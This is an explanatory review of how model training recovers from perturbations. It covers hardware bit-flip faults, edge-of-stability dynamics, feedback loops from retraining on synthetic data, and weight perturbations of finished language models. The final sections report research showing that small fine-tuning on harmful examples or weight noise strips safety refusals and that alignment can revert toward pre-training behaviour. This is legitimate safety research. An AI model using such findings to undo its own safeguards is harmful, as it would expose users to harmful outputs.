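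The effect of a fault also depended on where in the training step it occurred. Each step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Flipping the highest exponent bit produced NaN ("not a number") values, which can halt training, in almost all the matrix multiplications of both passes. Other faults in the forward pass rarely caused more than spikes in the loss that disappeared immediately. Faults in the backward pass directly affect the weight update, and they caused most of the damage. Faults in either pass left the weights different from those of the fault-free run.

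Whether training could repair the faults depended on how often they occurred. The 60-million-parameter model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps, both without faults and with a damaging backward fault in one step out of a thousand. The loss was 4.33 with faults in one step out of a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault at every step. In a separate test, a one-step fault at step 500 had no measurable effect on the loss by step 1,000, while a nine-step fault left the loss at 4.35.

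The state also includes the optimiser's memory. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each update. The average of the squares keeps 99.9% of its value at every step, so a large spike takes almost 700 steps to fade by half. If the spike makes the average infinite, it stays infinite, so every later update is zero and training stops permanently. Most developers therefore clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. Clipping prevented the permanent stall, but it doesn't correct the direction of a corrupted gradient.

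To limit the remaining damage, Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the weight updates. After a sudden jump, the system discards the step and computes it again. They tested this over 10,000 steps with a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. The table gives the final loss:

| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
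| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The check slowed training by about 1%. Without it, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. This average doesn't measure the delay from an isolated fault. Under the bound that Qiao and colleagues derived, the delay from a series of faults comes mainly from the most recent ones, because training has had time to erase the effects of the earlier ones.

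*TrainSDC* reports a different pattern for the forward pass. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps of two models of about 130 million parameters. Faults in most parts of the network caused large jumps in the loss that later faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier words each word attends to, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Even this difference was small, measured against repeated fault-free runs whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005. The experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues could not have detected effects of that size.

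Xia and colleagues designed a separate defence for each kind of fault. In the forward pass, their system computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results, checks for sudden changes of scale elsewhere, and repeats a step if either check fails. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ and divides the gradients by the same number before the update. The larger gradients have more exponent bits set to 1, so a bit flip is more likely to shrink a value than to enlarge it.

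They tested the system on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, both trained from random weights, with 813 faults in 814 steps. The table gives the increase in the final loss over a fault-free run:

| Model | Values corrupted per fault | No protection | Method of Altenbernd and colleagues | TrainSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 10 | 0.0172 | 0.0108 | 0.0000 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100,000 | Diverged | 0.0054 | 0.0006 |
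| Qwen3-0.6B | 10 | 0.0230 | 0.0139 | 0.0000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100,000 | Diverged | 0.0038 | 0.0006 |

TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on the Qwen model. The older method did better against the larger faults, probably because larger faults are easier to detect.

In both studies, the researchers switched the faults off while repeating a step, whereas a failing chip would keep producing them. Recomputation also isn't recovery in the strict sense, because it keeps the corrupted update out of the weights and so leaves training with nothing to repair. The unprotected runs test how training itself responds to corrupted updates, and they show that it tolerates rare faults but fails when faults are frequent.

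### Curvature and the step size

The same pattern would follow from a contraction, but the training of deep networks generally isn't one. The loss (a² + 10b²)/2 shows why. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on this loss contracts. With a step size of 0.21, the rule becomes

a → 0.79a, b → b − 0.21·10b = −1.1b.

The error in b changes sign and grows by 10% at every step. An error of 0.001 exceeds 13 after 100 steps.

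If the loss has curvature λ in some direction and the step size is η, each step multiplies an error in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if λ lies between 0 and 2/η, which is about 9.5 for a step size of 0.21. In a flat direction, λ is 0 and the factor is 1, so training never removes the error. Where the curvature is negative, the error grows. As c approaches 1, the bound on the number of extra steps goes to infinity.

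Training also tends to reach the upper limit. The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training networks by gradient descent on the full dataset. It kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value for the rest of training. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the hovering the edge of stability.

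In one run, with a step size of 0.01, the threshold was 200. Once the sharpness passed it, the weights began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, and the swings grew as they would on a simple quadratic loss. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. The quadratic model predicts divergence from there, but the loss came down again and kept falling over the long run, with further ups and downs. In another run, the step size dropped from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began rising from 200 and stopped at 300, so the larger step size had been limiting it.

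Sufficiently small steps avoid the threshold but make training slow. With steps too small for the threshold to affect training, the sharpness of one image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so keeping that network in the stable range throughout would require a step size below 0.0009. For gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9.

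Cohen and colleagues do not know why progressive sharpening happens. The effect is weaker in very wide networks and on easy tasks. With small batches, which most practical training uses, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, but it still depends strongly on the step size and batch size.

### How training returns from instability

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the swings don't grow forever. A loss with only two weights, x and s, is enough to show the mechanism:

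loss = s·x²/2 − s.

This loss describes a valley with its floor at x = 0. The curvature across the valley is s, and the floor slopes downwards as s increases. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 follows

x → (1 − 0.1s)·x, s → s + 0.1·(1 − x²/2),

and the threshold 2/η is 20. Damian and colleagues divide the process into four stages. The numbers below start from x = 0.1 and s = 20.

1. **Progressive sharpening.** While x is small, s rises by about 0.1 per step, because moving down the valley leads to where it is narrower.
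2. **Blow-up.** Once s is above 20, x changes sign at each step and grows. After 25 steps its size is about 1.5, and s has reached 22.2.
3. **Self-stabilisation.** When the size of x exceeds √2, the term x²/2 is larger than 1 and s begins to fall. Since the term contains the square of x, swings to either side push s down, and the pushes add up even though the swings themselves cancel out.
4. **Return to stability.** By step 32, s is below 20. The size of x peaks at 4.6 and then shrinks. At step 38, s reaches its lowest value, 16.6, and sharpening resumes.

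At the peak of the swing, the loss is about 193, compared with −20 on the valley floor. This rise corresponds to the loss spikes that Cohen and colleagues observed.

The same feedback operates in a large network. Let x be the displacement in the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. A quadratic approximation of the loss treats the sharpness as constant, so it cannot represent the third stage. Damian and colleagues add the next term, the cubic one, and obtain

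x → −(1 + ηy)·x, y → y + η·(α − βx²/2).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent increases the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. Both are 1 in the example. The sharpness starts to fall once |x| exceeds √(2α/β).

When the step size is small, these equations keep a certain combination of x and y constant, as a frictionless pendulum keeps its energy, so the swings repeat without growing or fading. A perturbation that moves the system onto a larger swing leaves it there, so in this approximation the state stays bounded but doesn't return to a resting point. The mechanism also acts only on the sharpness, which it brings back to about 2/η. If a fault moves the weights along the valley floor, the mechanism doesn't return them to their earlier path.

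### Theorems and formal derivations

The four-stage account is a heuristic derivation, but Damian and colleagues also prove a theorem. They compare gradient descent with a constrained path, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the weights onto the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component in the sharpest direction. The theorem predicts the gap between the two, up to small error terms, under conditions that require descent to keep pushing the sharpness up along the path and only one curvature to reach the threshold. They checked these conditions experimentally on standard networks but did not prove them for those networks. The projection also does not make the process nonexpansive, because the set of weights with limited sharpness need not be convex.

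In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed one simple function and showed rigorously why gradient descent on it, from a large region of starting points, ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

For full-sized analyses, researchers mostly rely on the central flow, a smooth curve that follows the average position of the swinging weights. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) introduced it. When only one curvature is at the threshold, the average weights w change at the rate

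−η·(gradient of the loss + (σ²/2)·gradient of the sharpness),

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. It takes whatever value keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/η. In the two-weight example σ² is 2, which holds s at 20.

The central flow predicted long training runs accurately in experiments, but the argument for it was informal. According to the same work, computing the flow is feasible only for small networks and data sets. Its accuracy falls at large step sizes and is lower for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than for squared error. The flow may also fail for networks with ReLU units, whose output has a kink.

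Several works from 2026 give this picture stronger support. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) follow the midpoint of two successive weight settings and the line between them. They prove that their model has the correct threshold on quadratic losses and that its swings settle at a finite size on certain quartic ones. One such quartic loss is 11w² − w⁴/4, whose curvature at 0 is 22. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent follows w → −1.2w + 0.1w³. From 0.01, the swings grow until the weight alternates between √2 and −√2, as their formula predicts. From 5, the next values are 6.5 and 19.7, and the weight diverges. So even where self-stabilisation works, a large enough fault can push the weights out of its basin of attraction.

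In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) replaces the imposed limit on sharpness with an equation for the size of the swings, which grow when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrink when it is below. The equations then cause the sharpness to settle near this threshold. Marion leaves open exactly when the derivation holds, but notes that it does not apply to quadratic losses.

*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* extends both flows to momentum methods, including AdamW. In it, Regis and Chewi (2026) start from an expression for two weight settings w and w′:

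L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η),

where L is the loss. Setting its derivatives to zero gives w′ = w − η·∇L(w) and the same equation with w and w′ exchanged. The solutions are therefore exactly the fixed points of gradient descent and the pairs between which it alternates, such as √2 and −√2 above. That statement is exact. The flows derived from the expression still depend on approximations, which the researchers support with experiments. The gradients in these equations are also exact, whereas language-model training estimates them from batches.

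*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) identifies a regime in which the central flow should be the exact limit of gradient descent. The loss must consist of a steep valley plus a gentle slope of relative size ε along its floor. As ε goes to zero, three timescales separate. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the cycle of self-stabilisation takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The derivation matches terms of equal size without bounding the remaining terms, and it assumes that the limit stays in the stable part of the valley. Berthier therefore describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, not theorems.

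In Berthier's main example, lopsided valleys damp the swings and nearly symmetrical ones amplify them. Real networks seem to damp them as long as only one curvature is at the threshold, but nobody has established why. When a second curvature reaches the threshold, a steady state generally no longer exists and the swings persist. Berthier observed this change in a small image classifier.

The two-weight loss above has a symmetrical valley, and the swings grow, peaking first at 4.6 and then at about 8. Between swings, x shrinks to about 0.001 and then to less than 10⁻¹⁵, which gives s more time to rise past 20 before the next swing can push it back. The third swing pushes s back so strongly that it becomes negative and the weights diverge. Berthier found a similar failure in a lopsided valley without any sideways slope to keep x away from zero. A slight sideways slope prevented the failure,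 and Berthier conjectures that the central flow's prediction generally requires some such small perturbation, which could also come from noise or rounding errors.

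## Retraining a model on its own outputs

Developers often retrain a deployed model on data that its earlier versions helped produce. We can treat one full round of retraining as the update rule and the parameters at the end of each round as the state. A bad batch of data then counts as a perturbation, as does a fault whose effects outlast a single training run. Later rounds may undo the damage or pass it on.

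### When a deployed model changes its data

If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Juan Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative and derive a condition under which retraining settles. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ). For any two models,

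|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ)·|θ − θ′|.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. When a data point moves by 1, the gradient of the loss changes by at most β.
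- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning that its curvature is at least γ in every direction of parameter space.

Moving the parameters by 1 shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient at the old optimum by at most εβ. Since the curvature is at least γ, the optimum moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so it converges to a single stable model by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

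For example, let a feature x be −1 or 1, and let the model predict that an event has probability 1/2 + θx. Suppose that deploying the model makes the true probability 1/2 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)x. Each retraining then changes θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ, which has the fixed point 0.25. After a fault moves θ to 1, the next values are 0.4, 0.28 and 0.256. Retraining does not converge to the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces, which has θ = 1/3, because more extreme predictions make the event easier to predict. In the earlier example by Miller and colleagues, where retraining leads to the worst model, the factor multiplying θ in the retraining rule is 0.75, and any factor between 1/2 and 1 has the same effect.

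Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even when the feedback is weak. Suppose that θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and deploying θ sets y to 0.01θ. Retraining moves any positive θ to −1 and any negative θ to 1, so it alternates between the two forever. The version of the theorem for limited data also requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables in each data point.

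If the feedback is too strong for a contraction, adding data that the model does not influence can help. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that when a share r of the data is independent of the model, the contraction factor becomes (1 − r)·εβ/γ. With εβ/γ = 1.5, retraining contracts once r exceeds one third. If the independent data also change over time, the stable model moves, and retraining can only follow it. Another approach is to change the learning algorithm. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo for algorithms whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Choosing at random among the models such an algorithm has deployed is approximately stable however the data respond, but the latest model may not converge.

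### Mixing real and synthetic data

A generative model that learns only from its own samples is a borderline case. Suppose the model is a bell curve with a fixed width and an adjustable mean θ. Its samples also have mean θ, so refitting returns θ and a displaced mean never recovers. If the data contain s synthetic samples for each real one, and the real mean is 0, refitting instead maps θ to sθ/(1 + s). With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, each round halves the error. The real share of the data is 1/(1 + s), so this rule agrees with the formula from Lee and Zrnic for εβ/γ = 1.

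The standard deviation is less stable than the mean. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose et al., 2023) proves that if each generation fits a bell curve to n samples from the previous one, the expected standard deviation shrinks by a constant factor per round. For n = 10 the factor is about 0.973, which leaves 6% of the original standard deviation after 100 rounds. For n = 100 the same shrinkage takes about 1,100 rounds. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse.

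Their main theorem concerns a loop that keeps all the real data and adds s synthetic samples per real one from the latest model. It uses three constants:

- e is the earth mover's distance between the real data and the best model that the architecture can represent.
- L limits how fast the Hessian of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a sample x, changes as x changes.
- a is the smallest curvature, in any direction, of the average log-probability of real data at the best model.

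Retraining is locally stable if

s·(1 + Le/a) < 1/2.

The proof starts from the parameters θ* that best fit unlimited real data. These are a fixed point: θ* fits the real data best by definition, and no model fits samples from θ* better than θ* itself. To find out whether retraining returns there, Bertrand and colleagues differentiate the condition that the new parameters maximise the combined fit. Let A be the Hessian of the average log-probability over real data, and B the same Hessian averaged over the model's own samples. The Jacobian of one round is then

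J = (I + M)⁻¹M, with M = s·A⁻¹B.

A and B average the same function over two distributions that are a distance e apart, so they differ by at most Le. Since the curvature of A is at least a, the operator norm of M is at most m = s(1 + Le/a). Expanding J gives the series M − M² + M³ − …, and adding up the norms of its terms gives

‖J‖ ≤ m + m² + m³ + … = m/(1 − m).

This is below 1 exactly when m is below 1/2.

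With a perfect model, e is 0 and the bound on the contraction factor is s/(1 − s), so s = 0.25 gives 1/3. The true factor in that case is s/(1 + s), or 0.2, because the terms of the series alternate in sign and partly cancel. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, later proved a sharper bound,

s(1 + Le/a) / (1 + s(1 − Le/a)),

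which applies if Le is below a and s is below a/(2Le). The difference is large:

| Synthetic samples per real one (s) | Le/a | Factor, Bertrand and colleagues | Factor, Ferbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | Not covered | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Not covered | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | Not covered | Not covered |

Both theorems guarantee a return to θ* only from within some neighbourhood of unspecified size, and both assume unlimited samples. Bertrand and colleagues extend their result to finite samples by treating each round's sampling error as a continuing disturbance. With a contraction factor of 0.92, the long-run error can be up to about 13 times the sampling error of one round.

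### Image generators in the loop

Bertrand and colleagues tested the loop by repeatedly fine-tuning image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and on 70,000 pictures of faces. After each round, they compared the statistics of real and generated images. Every model trained on synthetic images alone diverged. When they kept the real images, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, was stable on the faces only for s below 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the same type of model was stable up to s = 1, the highest value they tried.

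The CIFAR-10 result shows that the original condition is sufficient but not necessary, since no values of L, e and a allow s = 1. The theorem allows s to approach 0.5 only if the model is perfect, so the limit of 0.5 for faces does not confirm it. Bertrand and colleagues did not estimate L, e or a for their networks, so the experiments do not test the inequality. They also did not displace a model on purpose, so the runs show whether small errors build up over the rounds, which is weaker evidence about recovery from a large error.

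### Selection moves the fixed point

People often choose which synthetic images to publish. Ferbach and colleagues model this as a choice among K samples, where users are more likely to choose the samples they like better. If the next model trains only on the chosen samples, its output converges to only what users like best.

Suppose that half of all real images are landscapes, and that users who see one landscape and one portrait choose the landscape three times out of four. If p is the share of landscapes in the model's output, the share among the winners of random pairs is 1.5p − 0.5p². Training on the winners alone moves p from 0.5 to 0.63, 0.74 and 0.84, and eventually to 1. With equal amounts of real data and winners, the rule becomes

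p → 0.25 + 0.75p − 0.25p²,

which has a stable fixed point at about 0.62. Near it, each round shrinks a perturbation to about 0.44 of its size. Real data prevent the collapse here, but the loop now reliably returns to a biased model. Ferbach and colleagues prove in general that the real distribution stops being a fixed point as soon as users prefer some of its samples to others. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also showed the loop amplifying biases in the selection.

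### Accumulating data

In the experiments by Bertrand and colleagues, each synthetic batch replaced the previous one, but old model output stays on the web. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies a pool that starts with n real samples. In each round, the latest model adds n synthetic samples, and the next model trains on the whole pool. After 99 rounds, only 1% of the pool is real.

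The model can nevertheless provably stay close to the truth. With high probability, the error in its parameters is at most a constant times 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of samples per round. This bound does not grow with the number of rounds, and n has to grow only as a power of the logarithm of that number. The error stays bounded because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool. The batch in round t shifts the model by a random amount proportional to 1/t, so the total variance is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

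This result shows robustness, not recovery. If a bad batch moves the mean of the pool from 0 to 0.1, the next model generates samples with a mean of 0.1, and so do its successors. Without fresh real data, the mean has no tendency to return to 0.

The proof requires log-probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters. Barzilai and Shamir show that without this assumption, collapse can be almost immediate, even for a family of models that learns well from real data. In their first counterexample, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The family also contains models that place a little probability between 2 and 3, partly in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as its probability rises. The first model is nearly perfect but gives that interval a probability on the order of 1/n, so there is a fixed chance that at least one of its n synthetic samples falls there. If one does, the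 second model fits the pool best by putting a tall spike on that sample, and it ends up far from the true distribution.

That family depends on n. A second counterexample uses the same family for every n, and the number of rounds before collapse can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial and doubt that a counterexample could work without such extreme sensitivity to the parameters.

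In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) show exactly how much fresh real data the pool needs when the model is a bell curve. Each round adds a batch of real and synthetic samples to the pool, without labelling which are which. Let r be the real share of the batch and w the batch's share of the enlarged pool. On average, the round multiplies an error in the mean by 1 − rw. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if the sum of rw over all rounds is infinite.

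With batches of equal size, w is roughly 1/t. Any fixed real share is therefore enough, and so is a share that shrinks like 1/ln t. A share that shrinks like 1/√t is not, and the error settles above zero. Since w tends to zero, the factor 1 − rw tends to 1, so no uniform contraction factor exists and recovery can be extremely slow. For a fixed mixture and a pool of N samples, Turgeman and Tirer derive these rates:

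| Synthetic share of each batch | Squared error of the mean falls like | Growth of the pool needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1/N | 2 times |
| 75% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 90% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 99% | 1/N^0.02 | 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | Does not fall | – |

The squared error may also rise before it falls. Starting from 20 real samples and adding batches of 10, it rises by 25% when 90% of each batch is synthetic and by 62% when 99% is. In a pool of a million samples with 90–95% synthetic batches, removing the synthetic samples would help about as much as having 1,000 times as many real samples.

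Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 in this way. Image quality improved over its initial level with every mixture that included fresh real images. With purely synthetic batches it never improved, but it did not worsen without limit. When the synthetic share was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory for bell curves does not predict.

### What the theorems need from a language model

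A language model generates text by choosing among tokens (words or parts of words), and a setting called temperature changes their probabilities. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that are already likely. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) use a continuous-time equation to study how temperature affects retraining with h human samples per synthetic one.

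When two tokens are equally common in human text and T = 0.5, the model returns to equal probabilities after any displacement if h is above 1. At h = 0.5, a slight preference for one token grows until the model settles at probabilities of about 79% and 21%. So a moderate amount of human data can prevent total collapse but still leave the model in a stable, distorted state.

The theorem by Marchi and colleagues guarantees convergence for any number of tokens, but it requires far more human data than the examples need. In the two-token example, it requires at least 16 human samples per synthetic sample. For 50,000 equally common tokens at T = 1, it requires about five billion human samples per synthetic sample, although any positive amount would be enough at that temperature if there were no training errors. The theorem shows only that this rate of human data is sufficient, although Marchi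 and colleagues call it a minimum in their abstract.

None of these works measures the constants in its theorem for a large language model. These constants include ε, β and γ for performative prediction; L, e and a for the mixed-data loop; and the smoothness bounds that Barzilai and Shamir use. Barzilai and Shamir also need a positive lower bound on the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters in each direction. They argue that neural networks mostly meet their assumptions, at least approximately.

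For a standard transformer, however, a is zero. Doubling the value weights in an attention layer and halving the output weights that follow leaves every prediction unchanged, so the log-probability is flat in that direction and the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information is zero. The ratio Le/a is then undefined, and the stability theorem doesn't apply to the weights as they stand. A version that compares predictions instead of weights might avoid the problem, but it would need its own proof.

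Even s is unknown when the data come from the web. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. Work on language models also leaves a gap between what is proved and the system that is built. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proves that adding noise can prevent collapse by keeping the training data varied in every direction, but it presents the analysis as a justification for the method, not an exact model of its implementation.

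## How finished language models respond to perturbation

Researchers have also tested finished language models directly by changing their weights, activations or input text.

A system can recover from a perturbation only if the disturbed quantity can still change. A deployed model does not update its weights, so a changed weight stays changed. Its activations and text keep changing as it writes, so a disturbance to them can fade or grow.

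### Flat regions in weight space

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, perturbed the weights of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose a random direction in weight space and scaled its part in each layer to the norm of that layer's weights, so a perturbation of size 0.1 changes each layer's weights by a tenth of their norm. At points along this direction, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model did not refuse.

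For small perturbations, the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests stayed near its original level. Past a certain perturbation size, the rate rose almost as abruptly as a step function, and the model refused hardly anything. It still wrote fluent text at that point, so the lack of refusals was not just due to incoherent output. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin.

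A safety basin is a set of weights at which the model behaves well. Despite its name, it is not a basin of attraction, because a perturbed model does not return to its original weights. The formal definition that Yang and colleagues later gave only requires the attack success rate to stay below a threshold for perturbations of limited size along two random directions. If a perturbation moves a model to the edge of its safety basin, the model stays there, with less margin for the next perturbation.

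Peng and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its attack success rate from 100 and averaging the result over random perturbations of up to half the length of the weights. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. Fine-tuning on only 10 harmful examples took both models out of their safety basins. On a larger set of requests, the attack success rate was then 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. Llama-2 did slightly better, which is consistent with its higher score, but two models are little evidence and neither was safe afterwards. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, its attack success rate stayed at the original 0.2%.

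The flat region also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation. Removing the default system prompt from an early version of Mistral-7B lowered the same score from 74.1 to 20.8. Some perturbations made models safer. Attack prompts optimised against the original weights often failed after a small random change to them, although Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could optimise against several perturbed copies at once.

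*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports flat regions for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The regions were wider in larger models, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters showed a smooth decline instead. Flat regions appeared only when the researchers marked complete answers as right or wrong. When they scored the model's probabilities for answers, the scores changed smoothly. So a perturbation inside a flat region alters the model, but not enough to change its final answers. A difference in scoring may explain why Peng and colleagues had instead found that capability declines gradually from the start.

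Chen and colleagues then searched for the most damaging direction, keeping the perturbation the same length as the random ones. Every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Both results can hold because the weight space has so many dimensions. In a space with n dimensions, a random perturbation of length L typically moves the weights by only about L/√n in any one chosen direction. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, √n is about 87,000. Suppose this model fails once its weights move 0.01 in one particular direction. A perturbation of length 0.01 aimed in that direction would always break it. A random perturbation of length 260 typically moves the weights only about 0.003 in that direction, and fewer than one in 1,000 such perturbations would break the model.

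Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues followed three fine-tuning directions from Qwen2.5-7B:

- Towards the developer's own fine-tuned version, safety stayed flat over about the same range as under random noise.
- Towards a version trained on a general set of instructions, the flat region was narrower.
- After 10 training steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly along the direction of the update, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

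A test with random noise therefore can't stand in for a test of fine-tuning.

### A guarantee for noisy weights

Chen and colleagues obtain a bound that covers perturbations in every direction by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight before the model answers. This technique, randomised smoothing, was originally a defence against perturbed inputs.

Let s(θ) be the score, between 0 and 1, that a model with weights θ gets on a test. The smoothed score g(θ) is the average of s(θ + ε) over the noise ε. How far can g fall if fine-tuning moves the weights by δ?

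Before and after the move, g averages the same function s over two clouds of noisy weights. The clouds have the same shape, and their centres are |δ| apart. Suppose for now that s is always 0 or 1 and that g(θ) = p, so the good points, where s = 1, hold a share p of the first cloud. The score falls furthest if the good points lie where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. Let t be the displacement from θ measured along δ. The density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

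exp((t·|δ| − |δ|²/2) / σ²),

which depends only on t and grows with it. In the worst case, then, s is 1 wherever t is below some cutoff c and 0 beyond it.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first cloud gives Φ(c/σ) = p, so c = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the second cloud t is centred on |δ| instead of 0, and the share of good points is Φ((c − |δ|)/σ). Therefore

g(θ + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

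The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics implies that no function with values between 0 and 1 does worse than this cutoff, so the bound holds for any score in that range.

Chen and colleagues apply the bound to refusals of harmful requests by Qwen2.5-7B. With σ = 0.003, their statistical test supports a smoothed score of at least 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guaranteed score reaches 0.5 when |δ| is 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038:

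| Distance the weights have moved | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

These distances measure the total change across all 7.6 billion weights. The noise has a length of about σ√n ≈ 0.003 × 87,000, or roughly 260. The model tolerates this noise, but the guarantee falls to 0.5 after a directed change almost 70,000 times shorter, at 0.0038. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight near 0.02 can only change in steps of about 0.00012. Moving 1,000 such weights by one step each would reach that distance, and practical fine-tuning is likely to change the weights by much more.

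A better derivation can't increase this distance, because a model that fails abruptly past a cutoff in one direction meets the bound exactly. Increasing it requires either more information about the model or a larger σ. Chen and colleagues tried a larger σ by pre-training a 127-million-parameter model with noise of 0.01 on its weights. During fine-tuning, it lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with other optimisers. This is useful experimental evidence, but even with σ = 0.01 and a smoothed score of 0.9, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 at a distance of only 0.013.

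The theorem guarantees robustness, not recovery, and only for the average over many noisy copies, not for the original model or any one copy. Chen and colleagues give a further theorem for a single copy, but it requires a limit on how fast s can change with the weights. No such limit exists when s counts right and wrong answers, because s then changes in jumps. An average of 0.9 implies only that at most a fifth of the noisy copies score 0.5 or less.

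### Where further training leads

Further training does change the weights, so it could in principle restore an earlier behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that it tends to restore the wrong one, the behaviour the model had before alignment. A developer first pre-trains a model on a huge collection of text, then aligns it by training it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if a simple procedure that uses far less data than the alignment did can bring its behaviour back close to that of the pre-trained model.

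A theorem by Ji and colleagues treats a model as a way to compress its training data, since text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the smaller alignment set and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both D₁ and D₂ less well, but its compression of D₂ worsens faster, by a factor on the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. If D₁ is 10,000 times as large as D₂, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

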